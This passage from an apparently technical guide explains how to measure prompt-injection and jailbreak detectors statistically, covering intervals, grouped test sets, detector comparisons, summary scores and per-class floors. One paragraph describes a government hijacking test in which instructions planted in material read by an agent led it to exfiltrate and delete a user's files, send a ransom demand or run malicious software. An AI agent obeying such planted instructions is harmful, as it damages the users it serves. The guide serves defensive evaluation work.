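The exact interval is the better choice when a promise depends on the number, such as a contract that caps the false-positive rate or a release rule that requires a minimum recall, because an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm there than one that is too narrow. It also suits results with very few errors. The detector that Azov and colleagues built on Phi-3.5 flagged 3 of 600 harmless text inputs, which gives an exact interval of 0.10% to 1.5%. Their target of 0.1% is at the bottom of that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the detector missed it.

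### No errors at all, and how many examples a claim needs

A system that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless inputs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest rate that is still plausible after such a test. For small *f* the answer is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 inputs produce no false alarms, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no false alarms.

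The same reasoning works for recall. If the true recall were 95%, the chance of catching 59 attacks out of 59 would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A team that wants to claim at least 95% recall therefore needs 59 attacks with no misses. Any error raises the requirement:

| Errors in the test | Attacks needed to support 95% recall | Attacks needed to support 99% recall | Harmless inputs needed to support a 0.1% FPR |
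|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

The team has to choose the test size in advance. If the detector misses one of the first 59 attacks and the team keeps adding attacks until the result fits some row of the table, a weak detector gets several chances to pass.

The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk on one side. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/*n*. Azov and colleagues used the two-sided interval for zeros from differently tuned versions of their detector. They report an upper limit of 0.57% for one version, which missed none of 646 attacks containing images, and 0.80% for another, which flagged none of 460 harmless images. Printing those limits beside the zeros is good practice, and it lets readers see that 460 harmless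 images were too few to confirm the 0.1% target, even with no false alarms.

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, detector A's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000 for half of its alerts to be real. A test that supported such a rate would need about 33,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. This is feasible for ordinary chat, where harmless inputs are usually easy to collect, but it may not be for tool outputs, which someone has to generate by running an agent.

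When errors are common, the team can instead choose the number of examples by deciding how wide an interval it will accept. To estimate a rate *p* to within ±*w*, it needs roughly 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² examples. Estimating detector A's 40% recall on encoded text to within five points would take about 370 attacks, seven times as many as the test had. Halving the width takes four times as many examples. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to weigh precision against cost in the same way, though its advice is for tests of capability, not safeguards.

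### Classes too small for a percentage

Rai's detector for document-fetching systems labels inputs as safe, malicious or suspicious. Its overall accuracy was 97.4% on 659 test records, but only six of those were suspicious. The detector labelled one of the six correctly, which is 17%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 56%. Rai makes the 17% much more useful to a reader by printing the interval, calling the estimate too noisy to trust, and warning that the overall accuracy should not be read as covering this class. He also reports that the detector labelled four of the five misses malicious, so a product that blocks malicious inputs would have stopped them.

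Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş list CASCADE's recall for 31 types of attack, 15 of which have a single record and so show either 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is 21% to 100% for one catch in one attempt and 0% to 79% for one miss, so single-record types at opposite extremes could have the same true detection rate. The researchers warn that results for types with fewer than 20 records are only descriptive, but a reader who skims the column will see seven types with 0% recall.

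Twenty is a reasonable cut-off for a scorecard too. With 20 examples, an observed rate of 50% has an interval of 30% to 70%, which is about as wide as an interval can be and still be useful. With fewer than 20, the row should give only the count, such as "1 of 6". Small counts can still be informative if they are lopsided enough. The detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* caught six of six attacks in some families and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. The intervals are 61% to 100% and 3% to 56%, which don't overlap, so some real difference is likely.

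### Examples that are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that each example is a separate piece of evidence. Test sets often break this assumption because writing attacks is slow, so developers write a few and then reword or disguise each one several times. If a detector misses the original, it will probably miss the variants too.

CASCADE's test set is an extreme case. About two thirds of its 5,000 records consist of a fixed piece of text, such as an imitation of a tool's output, wrapped around another text, and nearly always that other text is also in the set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped each text with its duplicates and wrapped copies and found at most 1,286 independent groups, the largest with 11 records. They then computed intervals by resampling whole groups:

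1. Draw groups at random from the test set, returning each one after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Compute the rate from all the records in the drawn groups.
3. Repeat this many times (they did it 2,000 times).
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

| Result | Wilson interval, records treated as independent | Interval from resampling groups |
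|---|---|---|
| CASCADE, basic version: recall 94.8% | 94.0–95.5% | 93.7–95.7% |
| CASCADE, basic version: FPR 11.7% | 10.2–13.4% | 9.6–13.9% |
| Simple rule engine: recall 61.1% | 59.4–62.7% | 58.1–64.0% |
| Simple rule engine: FPR 6.0% | 5.0–7.4% | 4.0–8.2% |

CASCADE's false-positive interval became about a third wider, while the rule engine's became 75% wider. This is probably because the rule engine gave the same verdict on every harmless text and its wrapped copy, so the copies added no information about its false alarms. CASCADE often changed its verdict when the wrapper was added. The same test set can therefore contain more independent evidence about one detector than about another.

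The effect of grouping can be far larger. Miller computed standard errors, which determine the width of a confidence interval, for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when he allowed for questions sharing a passage. He suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions, which takes one extra column and lets readers see at once that the questions are grouped.

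Waibl and colleagues report the "design effect", the factor by which dependence between prompts multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error). In their own jailbreak set, each of 620 harmful requests appears in up to nine disguises. The design effect is 1.8, so intervals should be about a third wider than if the prompts were independent. For another set, they used a tool called BET to combine disguises in hundreds of ways, but applied them to only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. This set's design effect is about 53, so its roughly 8,200 harmful prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. They give no interval for the false-positive rate on this set because every harmless prompt in it contains the same sentence.

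If all groups have the same size *m*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose detector A's developer made the 50 encoded attacks by encoding each of ten requests in five ways, and *ρ* was 0.5. The design effect would be 3, so the 50 attacks would give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Using 17 instead of 50 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 28–54% to about 21–63%.

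Standard errors corrected for grouping are unreliable when a test has as few as ten groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, both the ordinary and the corrected standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. Resampling also works poorly on small samples. A developer with so few groups gains more from writing new base requests than from using a better formula.

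### Detectors that change their answers

A language model used as a detector may give different verdicts on the same text, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. At that setting, CASCADE's added model gave inconsistent verdicts on 23 of 360 sets of identical texts.

Running the test several times measures this variation but doesn't add examples. If detector A's developer ran the 50 encoded attacks five times and caught 20 each time, pooling the runs as "100 of 250" would shrink the interval to 34–46%, even though the developer had learned nothing about other encoded attacks. The developer should instead score each attack by the share of runs in which the detector flagged it, then compute the standard error across the 50 attacks.

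Miller works out how much repeated runs help when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Most detectors are far more consistent than that, so they gain less from repeats. Waibl and colleagues ran their content-moderation tests five times, and for every system the variation between runs was smaller than the Wilson interval. For detectors like these, testing new attacks is more useful than a sixth run.

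A scorecard should give the date of the run, because scores can change over time in ways that repeated runs in one week can't show. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on harmless requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, which they think was probably due to a vendor update. GPT-5.2's detection of harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points for reasons they couldn't identify. Some other systems' scores differed because the test software had changed.

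### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

Buyers often compare two detectors by checking whether their intervals overlap. If both ran on the same inputs, this wastes information. Inputs that both detectors flag, or both miss, can't show which one is better. McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which they disagree. Let *b* be the number that only the first detector flags and *c* the number that only the second flags. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should be similar. With 25 or more disagreements, the usual statistic is

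(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

On CASCADE's test set, the basic version flagged 143 harmless requests that the rule engine let pass, and the rule engine flagged 57 that the basic version let pass. The test statistic is (143 − 57 − 1)²/(143 + 57), or 36.1. Grouping in the records inflates this figure somewhat, but it is far above 3.84, the value that would be exceeded less than 5% of the time by chance.

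With fewer disagreements, the team can compute the coin-toss probability directly. Suppose a new version of detector A catches 28 of the 50 encoded attacks, up from 20. The two Wilson intervals, 28–54% and 42–69%, overlap. If the new version gained nine attacks and lost one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of an improvement. If it gained 18 and lost ten, the probability would be about 19%, and the improvement could easily be luck. Both cases have the same totals, so a reader needs *b* and *c* to distinguish them.

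In Waibl and colleagues' results, the larger Qwen3Guard model caught 94.9% of harmful requests, while PolyGuard and the small general-purpose model Ministral 3B each caught 92.9%. Qwen3Guard caught 34 requests that PolyGuard missed, and PolyGuard caught 12 that Qwen3Guard missed. The split between Qwen3Guard and Ministral was 46 to 25. The first split would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time and the second about 1.8%. The researchers tested ten pairs of systems, so they required a probability below 0.5% (5% divided by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction). By that standard, Qwen3Guard beats PolyGuard, but its lead over Ministral is unproven. If they had tested all 276 possible pairs, neither lead would have met the stricter threshold.

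Grouped examples affect paired tests too. On jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test that accounts for examples that share a base request, and two of the ten differences that had looked significant no longer did.

The scorecard should report the size of the difference as well as the verdict. Qwen3Guard led PolyGuard by 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. If the two had run on different test sets of the same size, the interval would have been about 0.0 to 4.0.

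### Reading the worst row

Readers of a scorecard with many classes tend to look for the lowest figure. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of ten classes, and the team tests 30 independent examples per class. The chance that a given class scores 80% or lower (24 catches or fewer) is 7.3%. The chance that all ten classes score above 80% is 0.927^10, or 47%, so there is a 53% chance that at least one scores 80% or lower, even though the detector has no weak class. A rule that rejected any detector with such a score would reject this one about half the time.

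The ordinary interval for the lowest row does not account for the reader choosing that row because it was the lowest. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction. With ten classes, each needs a 99.5% interval, which raises *z* in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 2.81. For 24 catches in 30, the interval widens from 63–90% to 54–93%. This protects against false alarms about weak classes but makes real weaknesses harder to see, which is a serious drawback when an attacker can choose the weakest class.

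A second test is usually better. The team writes fresh examples for the lowest class, preferably a few hundred, and reports the new result without pooling it with the old one, because the team selected the old one for being low. If bad luck caused the first figure, the second will probably be closer to 90%. Using 100 examples per class from the start, instead of 30, cuts the chance that at least one of the ten classes scores 80% or lower from 53% to about 2%.

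Detector A's result on encoded text is too low to be explained by this kind of luck. Correcting for the four attack classes widens the interval from 28–54% to 25–57%, which is still far below the headline 92%. If the 50 attacks are reasonably independent, the developer can start fixing the weakness without waiting for a second test.

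## Combining class results into summary figures

Detector A's scorecard now has four recall figures and three false-positive rates, each with an interval. Most readers want fewer figures, and the method of combining them can change which of two detectors looks better. Detector B, a second invented example, ran on the same 1,500 attacks and 5,000 harmless inputs as detector A. Its pooled false-positive rate is also 2%.

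| Attack class | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Indirect injection in tool outputs | 150 of 200 (75%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Encoded text | 20 of 50 (40%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Data exfiltration | 240 of 250 (96%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |

The next table lists the common ways to summarise per-class results for *K* attack classes. Class *k* has *n*ₖ test examples, a recall of *r*ₖ and a share *w*ₖ of real attacks, and each missed attack in that class causes a loss of *c*ₖ.

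| Summary | Formula | Judgement it contains | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Σ *n*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *n*ₖ | Every test example matters equally | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Class average | Σ *r*ₖ / *K* | Every class matters equally | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| Traffic-weighted average | Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ | Common attacks matter more than rare ones | 76.5% | 89.7% |
| Cost-weighted loss | Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ), plus the cost of false alarms | Damaging attacks matter more than harmless ones | Depends on the costs | Depends on the costs |
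| Worst class | Smallest *r*ₖ | Only the weakest class matters | 40% | 84% |
| Floors (here 80%) | Pass if every *r*ₖ reaches its floor | Nothing makes up for a class below its floor | Fails | Passes |
| Composite index | For example, the harmonic mean of pooled recall and 1 − FPR | Different kinds of result trade off at a fixed rate | 94.9% | 93.7% |

Detector A does better on the pooled average and on a composite built from it. Detector B does better on the class average, the worst class, the floors, and the traffic-weighted average for the mix of attacks described below.

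### Pooled and class averages

The pooled average, also called the micro average, weights each class by its share of the test examples. Direct injections therefore count 20 times as much as encoded attacks here, probably because the developer found them easier to collect. The weighting does not reflect a judgment about their importance.

Rankings in published results can reverse in the same way. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guard models, including EthicalEye, which caught 60.3% of all harmful examples, and GuardReasoner, which caught 51.1%. But GuardReasoner has the higher class average over the eight categories, at 57.7% to EthicalEye's 54.2%. Almost three quarters of the harmful examples came from a collection of toxic snippets, and EthicalEye is strong on harassment and profanity. It caught only 18.6% of the violent content, while GuardReasoner caught 87.7% of the violent content and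 18.9% of the profanity. EthicalEye also flagged more of the harmless text, so part of its lead on the pooled average may come from a lower threshold.

The class average prevents large classes from dominating, but it can give small ones a lot of influence. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests safeguards for agents, gives equal weight to six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 examples, so one example in the smallest counts about nine times as much as one in the largest. For detector A, about four fifths of the statistical uncertainty in the class average comes from the 50 encoded attacks.

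The class average also depends on how the developer defines the classes. If detector A's developer split encoded text into three classes (Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak), each with 40% recall, the class average would fall from 77.0% to 64.7%. Splitting direct injection into three classes instead, each with 97% recall, would raise the average to 83.7%. Neither split would change the detector's verdicts. This is another reason to fix the list of classes before the test and print it beside the average.

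A class average does not necessarily favour the more even system. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reanalysed a 2017 contest in which 37 teams' programs sorted tweets into three classes by sentiment. The organisers ranked the programs by class average. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, which average 68.1%. The fifth-placed program had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, which average 66.9%. It had no weak class and classified more tweets correctly overall than either winner, but the joint winner had a higher average because its 87.8% recall in one class outweighed its 51.4% in another.

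Opitz read the overview papers of 42 language-processing contests and found that only about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric. A metric's name may not identify its formula, so a scorecard should give the formula for any summary figure it reports. For example, two different formulas are both called "macro F1", and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team tuned its system with one of them and later learned that the contest organisers had used the other.

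### Weighting by traffic

A reader who knows the mix of traffic in a product can replace the test's weights with real ones. Suppose a company runs an agent that spends most of its time reading web pages and files. Of the attacks it faces, 10% are direct injections, 80% are indirect, 5% are encoded and 5% attempt exfiltration. Detector A's recall on that mix is

0.10 × 97% + 0.80 × 75% + 0.05 × 40% + 0.05 × 96% = 76.5%.

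Of the agent's harmless inputs, 50% are ordinary chat, 49% are tool outputs and 1% are security questions, so the false-positive rate is

0.50 × 0.2% + 0.49 × 6% + 0.01 × 22% = 3.26%.

The company should therefore expect 76.5% recall at a 3.26% false-positive rate from a detector whose headline figures are 92% and 2%. When attacks are rare, its precision would be about half what the headline figures imply. The new recall figure is also less certain, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 81%, because 80% of the weight falls on a class with only 200 test examples.

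Detector B's recall on the same attacks is 89.7%, almost exactly its pooled figure, because its recall varies little across classes. Its false-positive rate on this traffic is unknown because the developer has published only the pooled 2%, which readers can't reweight without the results for each benign class.

Teams can usually measure the harmless part of the mix by labelling a random sample of traffic. The mix of attacks is much harder to measure because a random sample contains so few of them. The detector's own alerts provide more examples, but they underrepresent the kinds of attack that the detector tends to miss. If half of the real attacks were direct and half were encoded, detector A would flag 97% of the direct attacks and 40% of the encoded ones, so 71% of the attacks it flagged would be direct. A team can correct for this by dividing the number of alerts in each class by the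 detector's recall for that class, but only for classes it has tested.

Attackers can also change the mix of attacks. Detector A has higher recall when nearly all attacks are direct. If all attacks were either direct or encoded, detector B would have higher recall once encoded attacks made up more than about 14% of the total. An attacker who discovers detector A's weakness against encoded attacks could push their share past that point in a day.

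*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes acceptance rules for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and much of the reasoning applies to detectors. If the real mix of classes is unknown or unstable, Lonkar recommends reporting the class average together with each class's own result, which avoids inventing a mix. This is sensible, although a class average is the same as a traffic-weighted average in which every class has an equal share. For most detectors, it makes sense to weight the false-positive rate by measured traffic and to report recall as a class average, alongside the recall for each class.

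#### When the mix changes

A pooled figure can rise even though the detector has become worse at everything. Suppose a team tests a detector each quarter on 1,000 attacks taken from recent incidents:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 485 of 500 (97%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Indirect injection | 375 of 500 (75%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| *All attacks* | *860 of 1,000 (86.0%)* | *925 of 1,000 (92.5%)* |

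Recall fell in both classes, but the pooled average rose by 6.5 points because the second quarter had far more of the easy attacks. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Using the same class weights for both quarters avoids this. With the two classes weighted equally, recall fell from 86.0% to 82.5%.

The same thing can happen when a developer adds examples to a test set between versions of a detector. If the new examples are mostly easy, the new version will look better even if it isn't. A scorecard that compares two versions should therefore give results for each class or use the same class weights for both versions.

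### Weighting by cost

Traffic weights reflect how often an attack happens but not how much damage it does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates the difference. CAISI planted five malicious tasks in material read by an agent that ran on an older Claude model. The average success rate of 57% does not show how the tasks differed in success rate or potential damage. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand, succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the harmless email. A third, to download and run a malicious program, was both damaging and frequently successful.

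A cost-weighted loss attaches a price to each error. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate on real traffic and *d* the cost of one false alarm, the expected loss per input is

*b* × Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ) + (1 − *b*) × *d* × *f*.

The result can depend heavily on the weight given to each type of error. In the test, detector A missed 30 direct, 50 indirect, 30 encoded and 10 exfiltration attacks, and detector B missed 100, 20, 8 and 25. Both raised 100 false alarms, so these don't affect the comparison if they all have the same weight. If a missed direct or encoded attack has a weight of 1, a missed indirect injection 5 and a missed exfiltration 20, detector A does better, with a weighted total of 510 for its misses against 708 for detector B. If the weights for indirect injection and exfiltration are swapped, detector B does better, with 633 against 1,110.

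Few companies know these prices with confidence. Lonkar would use money only where evidence supports the amounts, and would otherwise report error rates separately for each level of severity. A company can also work out the price ratio at which its decision would change. For example, on a service with 100 attacks in a million inputs a day, the higher of the two thresholds considered earlier for detector A misses 12 more attacks than the lower one and avoids about 19,000 false alarms. It is therefore cheaper unless a missed attack costs more than about 1,600 times as much as a false alarm. A manager who can't put a price on either error may still be able to say whether one missed attack is worse than 1,600 interrupted customers.

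### The worst class and other penalties for unevenness

The worst-class figure is appropriate when an attacker knows the detector's weaknesses and can choose any class. It ignores results for the other classes, so a detector with 84% recall on all four classes would tie with detector B. It also tends to be based on little data. Detector B's 84% comes from 50 examples and has an interval of 71% to 92%.

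Some formulas give a figure between the average recall and the lowest class recall. The geometric mean multiplies the *K* recalls together and takes the *K*th root. The harmonic mean divides *K* by the sum of 1/*r*ₖ. Low values pull both means down more than high values raise them. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) reviews indices that combine measures of national wellbeing, and suggests testing how strongly a formula penalises unevenness by applying it to a balanced profile and a lopsided one with the same plain average.

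| Formula | Two classes at 70% | One at 100%, one at 40% | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70% | 70% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 63% | 72.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 70% | 57% | 67.7% | 88.4% |
| Worst class | 70% | 40% | 40% | 84% |

Detector A misses 60% of one class, but the geometric mean takes only seven points off its score. Even the harmonic mean leaves it at 67.7%, which doesn't suggest a class that weak. These formulas can help to rank detectors, but readers can't identify the weak class from the result. A class average of 77% is the chance of catching a random attack from a randomly chosen class, while the geometric and harmonic means have no such simple interpretation.

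The same review recommends computing the ranking under several defensible methods and reporting how much each item's rank changes. Detector B ranks first under all four formulas in the table, so a buyer who cares at all about per-class results can prefer it without choosing a formula. If the order had changed from row to row, the buyer would have known that the ranking depended on the formula.

### The dispute over a single score

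One argument for a single score is that readers have to choose. A buyer comparing five detectors on eight rows has 40 figures and will probably buy one product. If the scorecard gives no summary, the buyer will make one, perhaps by counting how often each product comes first or by looking only at the top row. Other people can inspect and criticize a published formula, but not a buyer's private method.

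*CircleGuardBench*, a leaderboard from the guardrail company White Circle, gives each detector a single "integral score". White Circle says earlier benchmarks each covered only some of what matters in production, which made fair comparison difficult. The score multiplies a detector's F1 scores together, then reduces the result for errors during the test and for slowness. A perfectly accurate detector that takes longer than the acceptable limit can score at most 0.7.

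That cap is a judgement about how much speed is worth, and its effect is hard to see. If the product contains two F1 scores, a very fast detector with 0.84 on both would tie with a slow detector that makes no mistakes. If it contains three, the fast detector would need about 0.89 on each. The amount of accuracy a fast detector can give up therefore depends on how many accuracy scores are multiplied. White Circle, which chose the weights, also released two of its own models with the leaderboard and reported that they beat several competitors, so it has a commercial interest in the ranking.

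Artificial Analysis uses a milder version, in which the headline figure is the average F1 over three datasets, weighted equally so that ToxicChat, which supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, does not dominate. It leaves speed out of that average and publishes recall and specificity in separate charts, so readers who disagree with the headline figure can form their own view.

The main objection to averaging class results is that a strong result in one class can offset a failure in another. Lonkar proves that this can happen with any weighted average that gives every part a positive weight. With four equally weighted classes, a detector that catches everything in three and nothing in the fourth averages 75% and ranks above one that catches 70% in every class. Choosing different positive weights changes the size of the gap that the average can hide but doesn't remove the problem.

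A single score that combines recall with the false-positive rate (FPR) fixes how many false alarms count as much as one missed attack. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that such a score also assumes a base rate. A benchmark of mostly harmless items favours permissive systems, and one of mostly harmful items favours cautious ones. To limit such effects, the HiveTrace leaderboard takes the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR on each dataset, so a detector that flags everything scores zero. But a detector with 80% recall and no false alarms gets the same score, 88.9%, as one with 100% recall and a 20% FPR. On a service that receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, the first would miss 20 attacks and the second would raise about 200,000 false alarms.

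Real detectors can nearly tie in the same way. Averaged over four sets of jailbreaks, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 15.9%, and GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% with a rate of 12.5%. HiveTrace's formula would give them 87.2% and 86.9%. Yet GPT-5.4 missed over 40% more attacks and raised about a fifth fewer false alarms, a trade-off that only some buyers would welcome. Waibl and colleagues, who published those results, report detection, false positives, speed and cost separately for this reason. They object that *CircleGuardBench*'s composite score hides which detector to choose for a particular limit on delay. MITRE, a US non-profit that tests security products, likewise declines to rank the products it tests.

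Some averages don't measure a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a combined refusal score for language models, built from two benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another, and the average correlation between abilities on the different benchmarks was −0.18. A cautious model and a permissive one could therefore get similar combined scores for opposite reasons. Adding test questions would make the combined score more precise but wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

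In the tweet contest that Opitz studied, two systems tied for first place. The one listed first had 555 citations and the other had 271, though the second did better on most metrics. No other system in the top eight had more than 30. Citation counts depend on many things, but the gap suggests that readers rely heavily on the published order, even when the scores behind it are nearly equal. That supports White Circle's premise that people want a ranking, but it also means that a badly chosen formula can mislead many readers.

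The objections are stronger when the decision is whether to deploy a detector, because a summary score can't establish that a detector is good enough. It can still rank detectors that are all good enough.

### Floors first, then a few figures

A compromise is to set a minimum standard for every class and compare summary figures only for the detectors that meet it. Lonkar proposes this order for financial documents. A system that confuses payments with receipts too often is ineligible for automatic use, even if its overall score is higher than that of a system that meets every limit and goes on to the next stage. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice in industrial plants, similarly scores usefulness only for advice that has passed its safety checks. Lonkar's argument is mathematical and wasn't tested by experiment. It shows that minimum standards prevent hidden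 failures, but not that they lead to better purchases.

A floor is a minimum recall for an attack class and a maximum false-positive rate for a benign class. Both are necessary. Suppose a buyer requires detectors to catch at least half of the harmful requests drawn in ASCII art. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak test, only the two systems that also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art would pass. If the buyer also limited false positives, no detector would pass, and the buyer would have to handle ASCII art some other way or accept the risk openly.

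#### Observed rates or intervals

A team must decide whether only the observed rate has to reach the floor or the whole plausible range does. Lonkar requires the pessimistic end of the interval to meet the limit. With a floor of 80%, detector B's observed recall of 84% on encoded text passes the first test but fails the second, because with 42 catches in 50, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 74%, even on a one-sided 95% bound. If its true recall is 84%, the developer would need about 270 encoded attacks for an even chance of showing that it is at least 80%.

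The stricter rule protects the buyer from lucky results. A detector with a class truly below its floor has at most about a 5% chance of passing that class's test, however many other classes there are. But good detectors fail more often as the number of floors grows. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of ten classes, and the team tests 100 attacks per class against a floor of 80%. The detector must catch at least 87 in every class, and it will fall short in at least one class about 73% of the time. With 300 attacks per class, it would fail less than 1% of the time. A team that can't test many attacks per class should set fewer floors and keep them for the failures that would do the most damage.

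Reynolds planned strict pass thresholds for a test of how language models handle conflicting instructions but withdrew them before collecting any data. Each part of the test would have passed only if most of its intervals had lower ends above a fixed value. In small samples, the estimates that meet this requirement are often high by chance, so the results that pass exaggerate the true effect. He replaced the thresholds with one statistical model that pulls noisy results towards the average of their group.

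The warning applies to scorecards if buyers see only the detectors that passed, because the published figures for those detectors will be somewhat too high. A fresh test of the chosen detector would correct this. Reynolds's replacement is less suitable for attack classes, because pulling detector A's 40% towards the other three results assumes that the classes are broadly alike, and attackers look for a class that differs from the rest.

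#### Who sets the floors, and how people get round them

Lonkar requires the owner of the process that will use the system to set the limits before anyone examines the test results. For a detector, the owner is the deployer or the safety reviewer who will answer for a failure. The developer should not set the limits, because a developer who knows that detector A catches 75% of indirect injections could set the floor for that class at 70% so that A passes. A vendor with many customers can't know their floors in advance, and should publish the class results so that each customer can apply its own.

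Floors should be based on the level of error that is acceptable in the product. For an agent, the company can derive the limit on false alarms per output from the share of harmless tasks it is willing to have blocked. A recall floor is harder to derive because it depends on the damage a miss would cause and on the other defences in place. Whoever sets it should write down the reason so that others can challenge the number.

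There are several ways to pass a floor without improving the detector:

- **Merging classes.** If detector A's developer counted encoded attacks as direct injections, the combined recall would be 990 of 1,050, or 94%.
- **Adding easy examples.** With another 150 encoded attacks of a kind that detector A catches 97% of the time, recall on encoded text would rise from 40% to about 83%.
- **Dropping a class.** *Yuvion LLM* (2026) reports one average over all its risk categories and another that leaves out spam, on the grounds that the labels for spam are unusually ambiguous. Printing both averages lets readers judge the effect. Printing only the second would not.
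- **Relaxing a floor after the test.** Lonkar rules this out. A system that misses a limit may still be useful if a person reviews its output, but it has not qualified to work alone.

Buyers can guard against most of these by asking for the class definitions, the floors and the date on which someone fixed them.

#### Which figures to print

Floors don't distinguish between detectors that pass, and they can fail a detector at 79% while passing one at 81%, so the scorecard still needs summary figures. A buyer can discard a detector without weighting the measures if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining detectors form what Waibl and colleagues call the Pareto frontier, which their online leaderboard displays for detection, false positives, speed and cost. Comparing detectors A and B this way would eliminate neither, since each is better in two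 attack classes.

For the detectors that remain, four figures are usually enough: the average recall across classes, the lowest class recall (with the class named), the false-positive rate on a stated mix of traffic, and the delay the detector adds. Opitz also recommends reporting more than one metric, and naming several winners if there is no strong argument for a single metric. Akinrele and Gowda's tests of injection detectors support this. Transformer encoders, a kind of neural network often used to classify text, did best overall, but a simple model based on word patterns was competitive on a set of harmless prompts that were hard to classify.

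The class results should stay on the page below the summary figures because some buyers will need to leave out a class. A company whose software decodes all text before screening it can ignore the row for encoded text, and the class averages then become 89.3% for detector A and 90.0% for detector B. If its assistant also reads no outside material, the company can ignore indirect injection. Detector A is then the better choice on both remaining attack classes, provided it raises no more false alarms than detector B on the company's own traffic.

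## Showing that the test set supports the claim

Detector A caught 150 of 200 indirect injections. A buyer who expects it to catch 75% of the injections sent to the buyer's own agent makes several assumptions about those 200 examples. The detector must not have trained on them or on close copies. It must have detected them only by the attack itself. All 200 must be attacks, and real attackers must send similar ones. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that these assumptions hold.

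### Training data and the form of the input

Liu tested whether a detector's score on one public benchmark predicts its score on another. Liu ran fifteen detectors, and two general-purpose models acting as judges, on three sets of injections. For AgentDojo, Liu put the benchmark's own attacks wherever an outsider could write text, such as a calendar entry, which produced 432 injected tool outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from the InjecAgent collection to product names, which a marketplace seller could control, and got 584 injected outputs. The third set was 2,435 BIPIA emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions.

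Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark, so that it flagged 1% of that benchmark's harmless inputs. Choosing thresholds on the test data favours the detectors slightly. The results for six of them were:

| Recall at a 1% FPR | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
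| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its AgentDojo score is low partly because of the strict limit on false alarms. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the same injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs.

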